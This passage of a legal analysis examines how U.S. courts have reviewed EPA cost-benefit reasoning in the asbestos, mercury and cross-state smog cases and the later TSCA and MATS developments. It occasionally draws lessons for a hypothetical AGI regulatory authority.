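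For water and sewer pipe, the likely substitutes were ductile iron and PVC. EPA conceded that making either might carry a cancer risk similar to that of making asbestos pipe. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants could be causing as many as 20 deaths a year. The ban on asbestos pipe, by comparison, was expected to save about three lives in 13 years. Smith wrote that "a death is a death", whether the cause is asbestos or its replacement. Once a challenger produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, EPA had to compare its dangers with those of asbestos, but it did not have to find and test every substitute.

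Some banned products had no good substitute. EPA argued that a ban would push companies to invent one, and that they could apply for a waiver if they failed. The court agreed that bans can encourage invention, but it gave the waiver little weight because applicants would have to prove their case and EPA planned to grant waivers only rarely.

### Thirteen years of benefits and the "trump card"

EPA calculated benefits for only 13 years, up to 2000, and called any lives saved after that "unquantified benefits", which it then used to defend the most expensive parts of the ban. The court objected that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would be exposed to asbestos for more than 30 years after EPA had stopped counting. EPA could have extended the calculation quite easily, and the benefits it relied on were largely unquantified because it had not done so.

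The court allowed EPA to consider unquantified benefits, but only those that were still impossible to quantify "after the EPA's best attempt". Such benefits could "tip the balance in close cases" but could not serve as "a trump card" to justify any cost, however high. The ban on pipe was far from a close case. It would have cost $128 million to $227 million to save three lives. At $5 million a life, a typical estimate from the period, the ban would have had to save between 26 and 45 people to justify its cost, so the uncounted lives would have had to be at least seven times as many as the counted ones.

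The rule is more lenient than the phrase "trump card" suggests. EPA could have produced figures but chose not to, and the court expressly said that the agency could act without relying strictly on quantified risks, costs and benefits. An agency that had tried hard to produce a number and failed would be in a better position, though it would still have to persuade judges that the case was close.

The court also faulted EPA for discounting each life saved from the date a worker breathed the dust instead of the date the worker fell ill. At EPA's rate of 3 percent a year, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about 0.41 of a death prevented today. Because mesothelioma develops slowly, discounting from the onset of illness would have reduced the benefits considerably.

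### Late notice of the exposure estimates

To estimate how much asbestos workers breathed when they repaired or discarded certain products, EPA extrapolated from similar work, such as installing asbestos pipe. It called these figures "analogous exposure" estimates and announced them only after the public hearings had closed. They raised the estimated benefits of the whole rule by more than a third, from 120 discounted lives to 168. (The opinion elsewhere gives the discounted total as 148.)

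The effect on gaskets, the seals used mostly in car parts, was much larger. The estimates raised the projected number of lives saved from about 7 to 32. Without them, the cost per life saved would have been roughly $31–39 million instead of $6–8 million. EPA assumed that more than 50,000 workers were involved, although in 1984 it had estimated that 768 workers removed and installed gaskets. The challengers had no chance to question the discrepancy before the record closed. The court told EPA to put the method out for comment but did not reject it.

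### The cost of a life, product by product

The rule as a whole was not especially expensive. Dividing the lowest cost estimate by the highest estimate of lives saved gives about $2 million per life, and dividing the highest cost by the fewest lives gives about $5 million. The court instead examined the products one at a time, using EPA's own figures.

| Ban | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
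|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rule | $450–800 million | 148–202 | About $2–5 million |
| Gaskets | $207–263 million | 32 | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |

The estimate that the ban on shingles would save 0.32 of a life is a statistical average, equivalent to roughly a one-in-three chance of preventing a single death.

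The average for the whole rule is so much lower because brakes and similar parts provided nearly three quarters of the benefit at low cost. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, collected EPA's estimates for 21 of the banned products. Banning the 14 products with the lowest cost per cancer case prevented would cost about $49 million in total and prevent 186 cases, nearly all of them through the bans on brakes. Banning the other seven would cost about $481 million and prevent 15 cases. EPA could therefore have kept 93 percent of the benefit for 9 percent of the cost by not banning those seven. For some products, these figures differ from those in the court's opinion, partly because the exposure estimates differed, but the pattern is the same.

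Judging the products separately was sensible under this statute, since EPA could ban asbestos brakes without banning asbestos shingles. The court struck down the brake ban too, but because EPA had not studied substitutes or milder controls, not because of cost. It called EPA's work on brakes the agency's most impressive and said it would have been tempted to uphold the ban if the challengers had disputed only the figures.

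### The price EPA was willing to pay

The court accused EPA of having "basically ignored the cost side" of the statute. Van Houtven and Cropper tested something close to this accusation. EPA had considered banning 39 uses of asbestos and had banned 27 of them. For 31 of the 39, it had estimated both the cost of a ban and the number of cancer cases avoided. The two economists fitted a probit model, a statistical method for explaining yes-or-no decisions, in which EPA bans a use if

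a × (cancer cases avoided) + b × (cost) + u > 0

The coefficient b is negative because a higher cost makes a ban less likely. The term u stands for everything else that affected the decision, such as politics. The absolute value of a/b is the highest cost per case at which EPA would typically impose a ban. It was about $49 million in 1989 dollars, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $37 million to $61 million. The model correctly predicted 87 percent of EPA's decisions.

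EPA had evidently considered cost. It did not ban asbestos missile linings, where a ban would have cost more than $3 billion per cancer case avoided, or the asbestos diaphragms used to make chlorine, where the figure was nearly $11 billion. But the implied limit on what it would require industry and consumers to spend per case avoided was about ten times the value of a statistical life suggested by studies of wages in dangerous jobs, which was roughly $5 million. The true limit may have been higher, because EPA had assumed that all substitutes were harmless and had not adjusted for how late the cancers would appear. If every case had come ten years later, the limit would have been $65 million. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 31 decisions, but it suggests that EPA did not ignore cost, as the court said it had, though it would accept a very high one, as the court also said.

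Van Houtven and Cropper also give a reason for the 13-year period that the opinion does not. EPA assumed that manufacturers would have stopped using asbestos in these products by the end of it even without a ban. If so, the choice was less arbitrary than the court believed, but the ban would also have saved few additional lives by preventing exposure after 2000, and EPA could hardly rely on those lives to justify the ban on pipe. The count covered cancers from 13 years of exposure, and most of those cancers would appear much later. One estimate that the two economists cite put half of them between 2025 and 2054 and another 30 percent after that.

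### Whether the court asked too much

Critics argue that the court demanded more than the statute required. TSCA required EPA to have a "reasonable basis" for finding an unreasonable risk and to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. It did not tell EPA to calculate costs and benefits for each measure on its list. The court acknowledged that Congress had not ordered a "full-scale cost-benefit analysis", but it asked for something very close to one. With dozens of products and several possible measures for each, EPA would have needed hundreds of estimates.

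It is also doubtful that the statute lists the measures from most to least burdensome. The last measure included orders that a manufacturer replace or buy back its products, which can easily cost more than the warning labels listed third. Congress may simply have been listing EPA's options.

Defenders of the ruling reply that EPA had skipped steps the statute plainly required. Congress had told it to consider the availability of substitutes, but EPA refused to assess their dangers even after a study it had commissioned gave reason for concern. EPA conceded in its brief that a total ban was proper only if nothing else could adequately deal with the risk, yet it never made a proper finding that nothing else could. The court also accepted several of EPA's choices. It let EPA treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous and use TSCA for hazards that fell under several agencies' authority.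 It also let EPA ban products that manufacturers had already abandoned and products not yet invented, even though nobody can calculate the cost of losing the latter.

The defenders are more persuasive on substitutes and on the need for some comparison with milder rules, but the critics are more persuasive on how much calculation to require. For most products, it should have been enough to explain, with reasons, why labels and dust controls would fall short. The court could also have left the brake ban in force while EPA did the missing work, but it vacated the rule except for the ban on products already off the market in July 1989.

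EPA never reissued the ban, although the opinion explained fairly clearly what the agency would have to fix. The decision discouraged EPA from regulating existing chemicals under TSCA for decades, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026). People who wanted to change the statute regularly cited asbestos as their main example.

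### The 2016 amendment and its first test

In 2016, Congress amended this part of TSCA to remove the "least burdensome" requirement and to make EPA decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains. If EPA finds such a risk, it must regulate the chemical to the extent necessary to remove the risk. EPA considers costs, benefits and alternatives later, when it chooses the restrictions. Congress kept the substantial-evidence standard.

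The amendment has helped EPA less than its supporters hoped, at least in the Fifth Circuit. On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, that court struck down a 2024 rule that prohibited 40 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent and paint stripper, and restricted 13 others. According to the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, this was the first substantive federal court ruling on how EPA must evaluate and restrict chemicals under the amended law.

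According to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the court held that EPA must show by substantial evidence that a ban is "necessary" to deal with a risk it has identified, and found that EPA had not seriously considered feasible alternatives. These demands resemble those of 1991, though the court now based them on different statutory language. EPA does not have to work through the alternatives from least to most strict and calculate the cost of each, but it still has to explain why a milder rule would fail. The court also required a separate finding of risk for each use of a chemical, whereas EPA had made one finding for methylene chloride as a whole.

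The judges gave EPA no deference on the meaning of "unreasonable risk". They called it "a prudential baseline set by the statute", and therefore a matter for courts to interpret after *Loper Bright*. They added that TSCA authorizes nothing "like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle", as quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. Judges can thus use a word like "unreasonable" to review how cautious an agency has been, even where Congress has taken cost out of the risk finding.

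Some of EPA's trouble came from its evidence. It set the short-term exposure limit at 16 ppm, compared with OSHA's 125 ppm, and relied on a single study of 12 people without adequately explaining why it set other studies aside. It also assumed that workers would not wear protective equipment, although companies had submitted evidence that many did. The advocacy group Toxic-Free Future objected that the chemical was known to kill and that Congress had changed the law so that EPA could finally act, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*. EPA has until December 14 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, which binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit. Challenges to EPA's rules on two other solvents are pending in the Third and Eighth Circuits, which could read the statute differently.

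### The 2024 asbestos ban

In March 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type still in commercial use in the United States. *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* (Rodgers, 2026) reports that the rule phases out six uses and gives some producers up to 12 years to stop. The rule covers the chlorine industry's diaphragms, which EPA had left out of the 1989 ban because of cost. Trade associations sued in the Fifth Circuit, arguing that EPA should have relied on exposure limits and other workplace measures. Unions and health groups also sued because they thought the rule was too weak.

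After the change of administration in 2025, the court paused the case so that EPA's new leaders could review the rule. In June 2025 EPA said it would reconsider parts of the rule, a process that could take 30 months. Pausing a lawsuit does not suspend the rule being challenged, although Mondaq's *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused As Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* described the resulting delay as a pause in enforcement too. EPA later dropped its plan to reconsider, and its lawyers defended the ban at oral argument on June 1, 2026.

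By then the trade associations had withdrawn their challenge to EPA's evaluation of the risk, in the American Chemistry Council's *2026 ACC Withdrawal of Issues* (2026). They still argued that EPA had gone too far by banning asbestos in chemical plants, so the main dispute was again whether a milder rule would have been enough.

On November 19 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's asbestos ban without deciding the merits, because none of the challengers had proved standing. The judges had asked only about standing at the hearing, according to E&E News' *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. The trade associations had treated their members' injuries as obvious and had not submitted evidence of them in time. "We require evidence", the court wrote, as the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports.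 The unions and health groups failed because a general claim of increased exposure did not establish a concrete and imminent injury.

The ban therefore remains in force, but the Fifth Circuit has not held that it is lawful. A chlorine manufacturer that sued in its own name and documented its costs would probably have had standing. Olin, a large company, had petitioned against the ban but withdrew its petition in May. The panel expressly declined to say how *East Fork* would affect later challenges to EPA's chemical rules.

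EPA still has to write a rule for asbestos already installed in buildings, which endangers people during renovation or demolition. In June 2026, after missing its deadline to propose the rule, EPA asked the public for more data on exposure and costs. It now plans to propose the rule by June 3, 2027, and says it needs the extra time to build one "that holds up when challenged". The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, which had already sued EPA over the missed deadline, has signaled it will oppose the delay.

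## The duty to consider cost after Michigan v. EPA

Congress removed cost from the risk finding under TSCA in 2016. Four years earlier, EPA had claimed a similar freedom to disregard cost when deciding whether to regulate power plants under the Clean Air Act, relying on a provision that did not mention cost. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that claim by five votes to four in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015).

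### The decision to regulate power plants

The Clean Air Act's program for hazardous air pollutants covers more than 180 substances, including mercury. Most industrial plants fall under it automatically if they emit more than a set amount. Congress treated power plants differently in 1990 because it was also passing limits on acid rain and expected those limits to reduce toxic emissions too. It told EPA to study the health hazards that would remain and to regulate power plants under the program only if EPA found such regulation "appropriate and necessary".

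EPA made that finding in 2000, reversed it in 2005, and reaffirmed it in 2012 after the D.C. Circuit threw out the reversal. Its main concern was mercury, which builds up in fish and can harm a child's brain before birth. EPA considered regulation "appropriate" because the emissions endangered health and the environment and because plants could install controls. It considered regulation "necessary" because the rest of the Clean Air Act had not removed the danger. It wrote that costs "should not be considered" at this step.

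An executive order separately required EPA to estimate the rule's costs and benefits. EPA estimated that power plants would spend $9.6 billion a year. It could put a money value on only a small part of the benefit from cutting hazardous pollutants, $4 million to $6 million a year. But the equipment used to comply would also remove fine particles and sulfur dioxide, which are not listed as hazardous pollutants. These side benefits (also called ancillary benefits or co-benefits) raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, and EPA expected 4,200 to 11,000 fewer premature deaths annually. The cost was therefore at least 1,600 times the quantified direct benefits but at most about a quarter of the total benefits.

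The majority did not rely on the larger benefit estimate, which included side benefits, because EPA had not relied on it, and *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) limits courts to the reasons the agency gave. EPA had written that the record "utterly refutes" the idea that its finding rested on side benefits, and it conceded in court that the cost-benefit analysis "played no role" in that finding. The Court left open whether EPA could have counted those benefits. EPA lost for ignoring cost even though, by its own estimate, the rule's benefits exceeded its costs by at least $27 billion a year.

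### Scalia's argument from "appropriate"

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, began with the *State Farm* principle that an agency must consider the relevant factors. He read "appropriate" as a broad term that includes all of them, a description he borrowed from Brett Kavanaugh, who had dissented on this point as an appeals judge. Scalia argued that cost was one of these factors because agencies had long treated it as central when deciding whether to regulate, and because money wasted on one problem is not available for another. He wrote that nobody would call it rational to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars' worth of health or environmental benefits.

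Scalia found further support in the surrounding provisions. Congress had ordered a separate study of mercury's environmental effects and the cost of controlling it. EPA cited that study as evidence that Congress cared about environmental effects, and he saw no good reason for the agency to ignore the reference to cost in the same sentence.

"Cost" here means more than what companies spend to comply. Scalia wrote that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost", including harm that the regulation does to health or the environment. The government had conceded at oral argument that, on EPA's reading, regulation would be "appropriate" even if the control equipment harmed health more than the emissions did. The Fifth Circuit had raised a similar concern about substitutes for asbestos. An AGI authority whose statute used the word "appropriate" would have to consider lost revenue, medical discoveries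 delayed by a restriction, and any advantage the restriction gave to less careful developers abroad. It would not have to accept the developers' estimates of these costs.

EPA argued that Congress had mentioned cost elsewhere in the Clean Air Act and must have left it out here on purpose. Scalia answered that a broad word can include cost without naming it, and that EPA had considered environmental effects although this provision did not name them either. EPA also argued that it could consider cost later, when deciding how strict the limits should be. Scalia compared this to deciding, without looking at the price, that it is appropriate to buy a Ferrari, and planning to consider cost later when choosing the sound system. Once EPA decided to regulate, it had to impose certain minimum standards whatever they cost, and here they would cost nearly $10 billion a year.

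### Kagan's defense of a decision in stages

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the rule would have been unreasonable if EPA had never considered cost, but she argued that the majority had looked only at the first step of a long process. The minimum standards matched what the best-performing 12 percent of similar plants already achieved, and those plants were businesses that had to control their own costs. EPA had grouped plants by fuel and technology so that none had to match a competitor with much lower costs. It had also let operators average emissions across the units at a site, and had gone beyond the minimum standards for only one kind of plant. At the end of the process, it had carried out a formal cost-benefit analysis.

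Kagan also argued that EPA could hardly have estimated the cost of its standards when it first made its finding, because it did not write them until years later.

Scalia replied that EPA had called cost irrelevant, which is different from promising to consider it later. He also doubted that the later steps controlled costs much. He argued that reducing a rule's cost from $11 billion to $10 billion does not make it appropriate if it brings $5 million in benefits, and that the cleanest plants might have installed their equipment because other laws required it regardless of cost.

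Kagan's practical point defends the 2000 finding well. It is weaker for 2012, when EPA had already estimated the cost and reaffirmed the finding in the same document that set the standards. A few pages explaining why the cost was justified would have made the rule much harder to attack. An AGI statute could easily have the same two steps, with the authority first designating certain models as dangerous and then restricting them. If the statute allowed designation where "appropriate", and designation automatically brought expensive obligations, the authority would need to consider cost at least roughly when designating a model.

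### What the Court did not require

At the end of the opinion, Scalia made clear that the duty was fairly light. EPA could decide, within reasonable limits, how to account for cost, and it did not have to conduct a formal analysis that assigned a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. Nor did the Court say that benefits must exceed costs, although Scalia wrote that no regulation is appropriate "if it does significantly more harm than good". An agency therefore cannot merely mention a huge cost. If most of the benefits have no monetary value, it has to explain why they are worth the expense.

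The Court also left the rule in force while EPA reconsidered. The first compliance deadline had passed in April 2015, two months before the decision, so although many plants had an extra year, much of the industry had already paid for the equipment.

### The statute's wording and the role of cost

Congress can exclude cost from an agency's decision. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that EPA could not consider cost when setting national air quality standards, because the Clean Air Act requires levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Congress had expressly allowed EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, and the Court would not read that permission into a provision about health. In *Michigan*, Scalia said that this principle did not apply to a broader phrase like "appropriate and necessary".

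Other statutes let the agency decide whether to consider cost. *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) concerned power plants whose cooling water intakes kill fish. The Clean Water Act requires these intakes to reflect "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The Court held that EPA could compare costs with benefits when applying this standard, but did not hold that it had to. In *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014), the Court also let EPA consider cost when deciding how much upwind states must cut pollution that drifts into other states.

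| Wording | Role of cost | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "requisite to protect the public health" | The agency may not consider it | *Whitman* |
| "feasible" | The agency asks whether industry can comply, not whether the benefits are worth the cost | The cotton dust case |
| "best technology available for minimizing" harm | The agency may weigh it against benefits | *Entergy* |
| "appropriate and necessary" | The agency must consider it in some form | *Michigan* |
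| "unreasonable risk" | The agency weighs it against the risk, unless Congress says otherwise, as it did in TSCA in 2016 | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* |

The word "appropriate" in a statute does not by itself settle whether an agency must consider cost. The definition in OSHA's statute also contains the word, but in the cotton dust case the Court gave priority to the more specific word "feasible". Scalia himself accepted that "appropriate and necessary" does not include cost in every setting.

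The Court decided *Entergy*, *EME Homer* and *Michigan* while *Chevron* was in force, and those decisions still stand. But when a new statute does not mention cost, judges will now decide for themselves whether it forbids, allows or requires the agency to consider cost.

### Opposite findings on mercury

After *Michigan*, EPA had to decide again whether regulating power plants was appropriate and necessary. It answered yes in 2016, no in 2020 and yes again in 2023.

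| Year | Finding | How EPA weighed the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | Considered direct benefits, side benefits and benefits with no money value |
| 2020 | No | Compared costs with the direct benefits it could put in money |
| 2023 | Yes | Weighed all the direct benefits, with or without a money value, and then added side benefits as further support |

In its 2020 finding, after a change of administration, EPA concluded that the costs "grossly outweigh" the quantified benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants, in the words of the American Public Power Association. But it kept the emission limits, which industry groups had challenged in the Supreme Court five years earlier. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Reaffirms it is Appropriate and Necessary to Limit Hazardous Air Pollution* reports that the whole industry had complied by then, and that power companies told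 EPA repeal would make it harder for them to recover what they had spent.

In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023), EPA reached the opposite conclusion by two methods. EPA preferred to weigh all the advantages and disadvantages together, including those it could not express in money. It gave particular weight to the people most exposed, such as families who live on fish they catch, and found that the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants were enough to justify regulation. The second method was a formal cost-benefit analysis, which included side benefits and showed a large net gain.

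By 2023, EPA estimated that without the rule, mercury from power plants might contribute to as many as 91 premature deaths a year, a loss it valued at up to $720 million. The mercury might also lower children's IQs by nearly 6,000 points in total, which EPA valued at up to $50 million. These were upper bounds, though EPA stressed that they left out many other harms. The two estimates total $770 million, more than a hundred times the original estimate of direct benefits but only about 8 percent of the projected cost. EPA also found that the rule had probably cost much less than projected, because plants installed fewer and cheaper controls. Even if the true cost was only half the projection, the upper estimates would equal about a sixth of it. EPA's preferred method therefore depended heavily on benefits that it could not express in dollars.

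The dispute was mainly about which benefits to count and how much weight to give them. EPA acknowledged in 2016 that "reasonable people, and different decision-makers" could disagree under the same provision. The new evidence does not explain the change from 2020, because EPA said it would have reached the same conclusion on the information available in 2012. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of the three findings satisfied *Michigan*.

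The rule's benefits exceed its costs several times over only if side benefits count. Otherwise, the case for it depends on unquantified benefits. The argument against counting side benefits is that the Clean Air Act controls fine particles through a separate program, and EPA might avoid the limits Congress placed on that program if it could justify almost any mercury rule by the fine particles it removed. But the lives saved are real whichever program saves them. Scalia's broad definition of cost also makes side benefits hard to exclude, because an analysis that counted a rule's indirect harms but ignored its indirect benefits would be biased against regulation.

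### The 2026 repeal

The Clean Air Act also requires EPA to review its limits on hazardous pollutants at least every eight years and revise them "as necessary". In 2024 EPA cut the limit on particles from coal plants to a third of its previous level and required continuous monitoring. It also tightened the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In February 2026, after another change of administration, it repealed all three changes.

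Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares EPA's analyses of the 2024 rule and its repeal. In 2024 EPA estimated that the rule would cost $790 million over ten years and bring $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. It issued the rule although the benefits it had valued in dollars were only about half the costs. In 2026 it estimated that the repeal would save companies $670 million but put no dollar value on the harm from extra pollution, including harm from fine particles and ozone, which it had valued two years earlier. EPA estimated that mercury emissions would be about 23 percent higher in 2030 but said it was too uncertain about the effects to value them in dollars.

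In explaining the repeal, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) cites *Michigan* for the idea that broad terms such as "necessary" require an agency to consider all relevant factors, including how costs compare with benefits. This reads the case somewhat too broadly, because Scalia's argument depended mainly on "appropriate", and he suggested that Congress would have asked a narrower question if it had written only "necessary". EPA has better support from the D.C. Circuit, which has held that "as necessary" lets the agency consider more than advances in technology. EPA had also considered cost in 2024.

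The larger change is that EPA now gives cost extra weight when the remaining cancer risk is below one in a million. It put the highest risk from coal plants at 0.3 in a million. Hart-Curran describes this as a departure from the approach of earlier administrations, including Trump's first. She also suggests that the repeal may be weak because EPA did not evaluate any limit between the old one and the new one, even though commenters pointed to EPA's own finding that 93 percent of the industry already met the stricter limit.

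EPA did not reopen the 2023 finding when it repealed the 2024 changes. Power plants therefore went back to the limits set in 2012.

### A general rule or a reading of one clause

The reach of *Michigan* beyond the provision on power plants is disputed. On a narrow reading, the decision depended on the word "appropriate", the neighboring provision on mercury and an extreme gap between costs and quantified direct benefits. Many commentators played down the ruling at first, partly because the Court had left the rule in force. They also noted that the decision did not threaten EPA's planned climate rule for power plants, because that rule was based on a provision that expressly mentioned cost.

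The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Michigan v. EPA*, argued that other readers were underestimating the decision. Scalia had written in general terms that reasonable regulation "ordinarily requires paying attention to the advantages and the disadvantages" of a decision. Before *Michigan*, an agency could usually choose whether to consider cost when its statute did not address the question. The comment warned that courts might now require agencies to consider cost unless Congress had clearly ruled it out. Courts might even find this duty in the APA's ban on arbitrary action, which would extend it to agencies whose statutes never use the word "appropriate". The comment predicted that such a duty would favor industry, since the price of equipment is much easier to calculate than the value of better health.

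Kagan's dissent strengthens the broad view. She wrote that, unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency must take costs into account in some way before it imposes significant burdens. All nine justices thus joined opinions that treat cost as normally relevant, and they disagreed mainly about when EPA had to consider it. The holding covers only one provision, and *State Farm* does not make any single factor relevant in every case. But a court that wanted to require some attention to cost under another statute could quote plenty of language from the opinions. The government has also adopted a broad reading, and a 2025 presidential memorandum invokes *Michigan* in directing agencies to repeal unlawful rules.

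An AGI authority would thus be unwise to ignore cost just because its statute did not mention cost. If Congress wanted the authority to act on danger alone, Congress would do best to say so expressly, or at least to make public safety the only criterion, as it did with public health in the provision at issue in *Whitman*.

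## The duty to explain a rule after Ohio v. EPA

An agency can calculate a rule's cost in detail and still lose in court because it left a question unanswered. EPA designed its 2023 plan to limit smog that drifts across state lines around cost-effectiveness. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five Supreme Court justices suspended the plan because they found that EPA had probably not explained why it would still be cost-effective if it covered fewer states than expected.

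### Limits for 23 upwind states

Ozone near the ground, a main ingredient of smog, forms when sunlight acts on other pollutants, including nitrogen oxides from power plants and factories. Wind carries this pollution across state lines, and an upwind state has little reason to pay for controls that mostly benefit people elsewhere. The Clean Air Act's "good neighbor" provision therefore requires each state to prevent emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet a federal air standard. States write their own plans first, but if a state doesn't submit an adequate plan, EPA must write one for it.

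In 2015 EPA tightened the ozone standard from 75 parts per billion to 70. It eventually concluded that 23 states had not met their duty to limit pollution that drifts into other states. Two had submitted no plan, and the other 21 had proposed no new cuts, arguing that their emissions did not cause the ozone problems downwind or that no cost-effective controls remained. In 2022, while the public was still commenting on its proposal to reject the state plans, EPA proposed a single federal plan, the Good Neighbor Plan, which covered 23 states in its final version.

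To set the limits, EPA listed the available controls and estimated what each cost per ton of nitrogen oxides removed, how far emissions would fall in each upwind state, and how far ozone would fall downwind. The cheapest controls brought large improvements, and each further step cost more and achieved less. EPA looked for the "knee in the curve", the point after which extra spending would do very little to clean the air, and applied the same cost threshold in every covered state. For power plants, the threshold was $1,800 a ton in the early years, enough to restart idle equipment or tune it up, and $11,000 a ton later, enough to install new equipment. For other industries, it was $7,500 a ton.

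EPA could impose its plan only on states that had submitted no plan or whose plans it had rejected. States challenged the rejections in regional appeals courts, and one court after another suspended them, which took 12 states out of the federal plan. Those 12 accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions EPA had meant to address. The plan still applied to the other 11 because EPA had included a severability provision, which keeps the rest of a rule in force when part of it cannot be enforced.

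### Cost-effectiveness with fewer states

Ohio, other states and several industries objected that EPA had calculated the "knee in the curve," the point past which more spending on controls reduces emissions only slightly, for 23 states together. They argued that this point might be different once the plan no longer covered the states producing most of the emissions.

Suppose a plan covers two states that have already made every cut costing less than $5,000 a ton. Raising the limit to $10,000 a ton would remove another 9,000 tons in State A and 100 in State B, and the combined 9,100 tons is a good reason to raise it. If State A drops out, the higher limit removes only 100 tons, and the knee of the cost curve for State B alone might be at $5,000.

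The objection is weaker than it looks, because State B's 100 tons cost no more to remove after State A has left, and each of State B's factories still gets the same reduction for its money. If EPA had based the $10,000 limit on the nationwide cost of a standard piece of equipment, the limit would not depend on State A. The justices' main technical dispute was over whether EPA had set its limits that way.

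### No answer in the final rule

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion began with EPA's justification for the rule. EPA had promised the most cost-effective improvement in downwind air and had calculated it for 23 states. Commenters had warned that EPA would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it did not reject all the state plans as expected. In Gorsuch's view, EPA gave no reasoned response. The severability provision showed that EPA knew states might leave, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA had defended the provision by citing public health and companies' need to plan ahead, but neither reason addressed whether the same limits would suit a smaller group of states.

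At oral argument, the government's lawyer could not say for certain that the calculation would give the same result for a single state. Gorsuch accepted that there might be a good explanation, but wrote that "it does not appear in the final rule".

EPA published an explanation in April 2024, while the justices were still considering the case. The agency wrote that its limits depended on what each type of plant could achieve at reasonable cost, so a plant's obligations stayed the same however many states took part. The majority would not consider this explanation because it came too late for the record.

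Gorsuch also faulted EPA for going ahead after courts had suspended its rejections of four states' plans. But EPA dates its own final plan to March 15, 2023, before the first of those orders, which came on May 1. The majority was apparently counting from the plan's later publication in the Federal Register.

### Barrett's dissent

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by the three liberal justices, thought the challengers were unlikely to win. The Clean Air Act lets a court hear only objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. Barrett found that most of the comments the majority cited concerned other matters, such as whether a particular control would work or whether paper mills belonged in the plan. The sentence about "a new assessment" came from an industry group called the Air Stewardship Coalition, which objected that EPA had proposed a federal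 plan before it finished rejecting the state ones. EPA had read the comment that way and answered it, in responses to comments that ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Barrett doubted that one unexplained sentence among thousands of pages was enough to alert EPA that it had to defend its method in case some states dropped out of the plan.

Barrett then argued that the limits appeared not to depend on the number of states. EPA had based its cost levels for power plants on national data about particular technologies. When some commenters asked it to use data only from the covered states, it refused and explained why a larger set of data was better. According to Barrett, EPA modeled particular states mainly to check that the plan would not force upwind states to cut more than their neighbors needed. She reasoned that if the plan did not cut too much with 23 states taking part, it could not do so with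 11.

The majority pointed to passages that suggested a larger role for the state models. EPA had called its findings on downwind air quality a "central component" of choosing the cost levels. Barrett acknowledged that the method for industries other than power was more complicated, and wrote only that the limits "appear" not to depend on the number of states. Gorsuch used her caution in his argument, though he did not claim to know whether they do either.

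Barrett also emphasized that the majority had found only that EPA probably failed to explain the plan, not that the plan was unreasonable. Under the Clean Air Act, a court may overturn a rule for a procedural error only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the rule would otherwise have been significantly different. EPA had since confirmed that it would have kept the same plan, and the states' lawyer conceded that a new calculation might produce the same or higher costs. The majority replied that the government had not made this argument in its briefs, and that the Act seems to treat arbitrary action separately from procedural error.

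Barrett's account of the comments is more convincing, because the majority had to combine several complaints to produce the objection it accused EPA of ignoring. But the severability provision shows that EPA had thought about states leaving, and the agency could have added a paragraph on why their departure would not matter. Although the ruling is doubtful, it gives agencies a practical reason to explain what happens if one of a rule's main assumptions fails, including the assumption that the whole rule will survive in court.

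### A missing explanation and a missing number

In *Ohio*, the majority asked only why EPA's existing numbers still supported the rule after it covered fewer states. It said expressly that EPA did not have to analyze every possible combination of states. EPA had already estimated costs per ton, emissions for each state and changes in ozone downwind, and it did not lose because numbers were missing. In the Benzene case, by contrast, OSHA had not found that the existing exposure posed a significant risk, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, EPA had not compared its ban with milder rules.

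If Barrett is right about the method, a short answer in the final rule would probably have been enough. EPA could have written that it set each limit from the nationwide cost and performance of a technology, so losing some states would not change the limit. If the limits did depend on the mix of states, EPA would have had to repeat at least part of the calculation or give another reason for keeping them. When an agency justifies a rule with a calculation, the duty to explain the rule can thus require further calculation.

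The duty to explain makes a precise justification somewhat risky. EPA had claimed that its limits were set at the most cost-effective point, so challengers could ask what would change that point. An agency that claimed only that its limits were affordable and would prevent serious harm would have fewer assumptions to defend. It would still have to answer good objections, but would not have to show that its limits remained the best ones.

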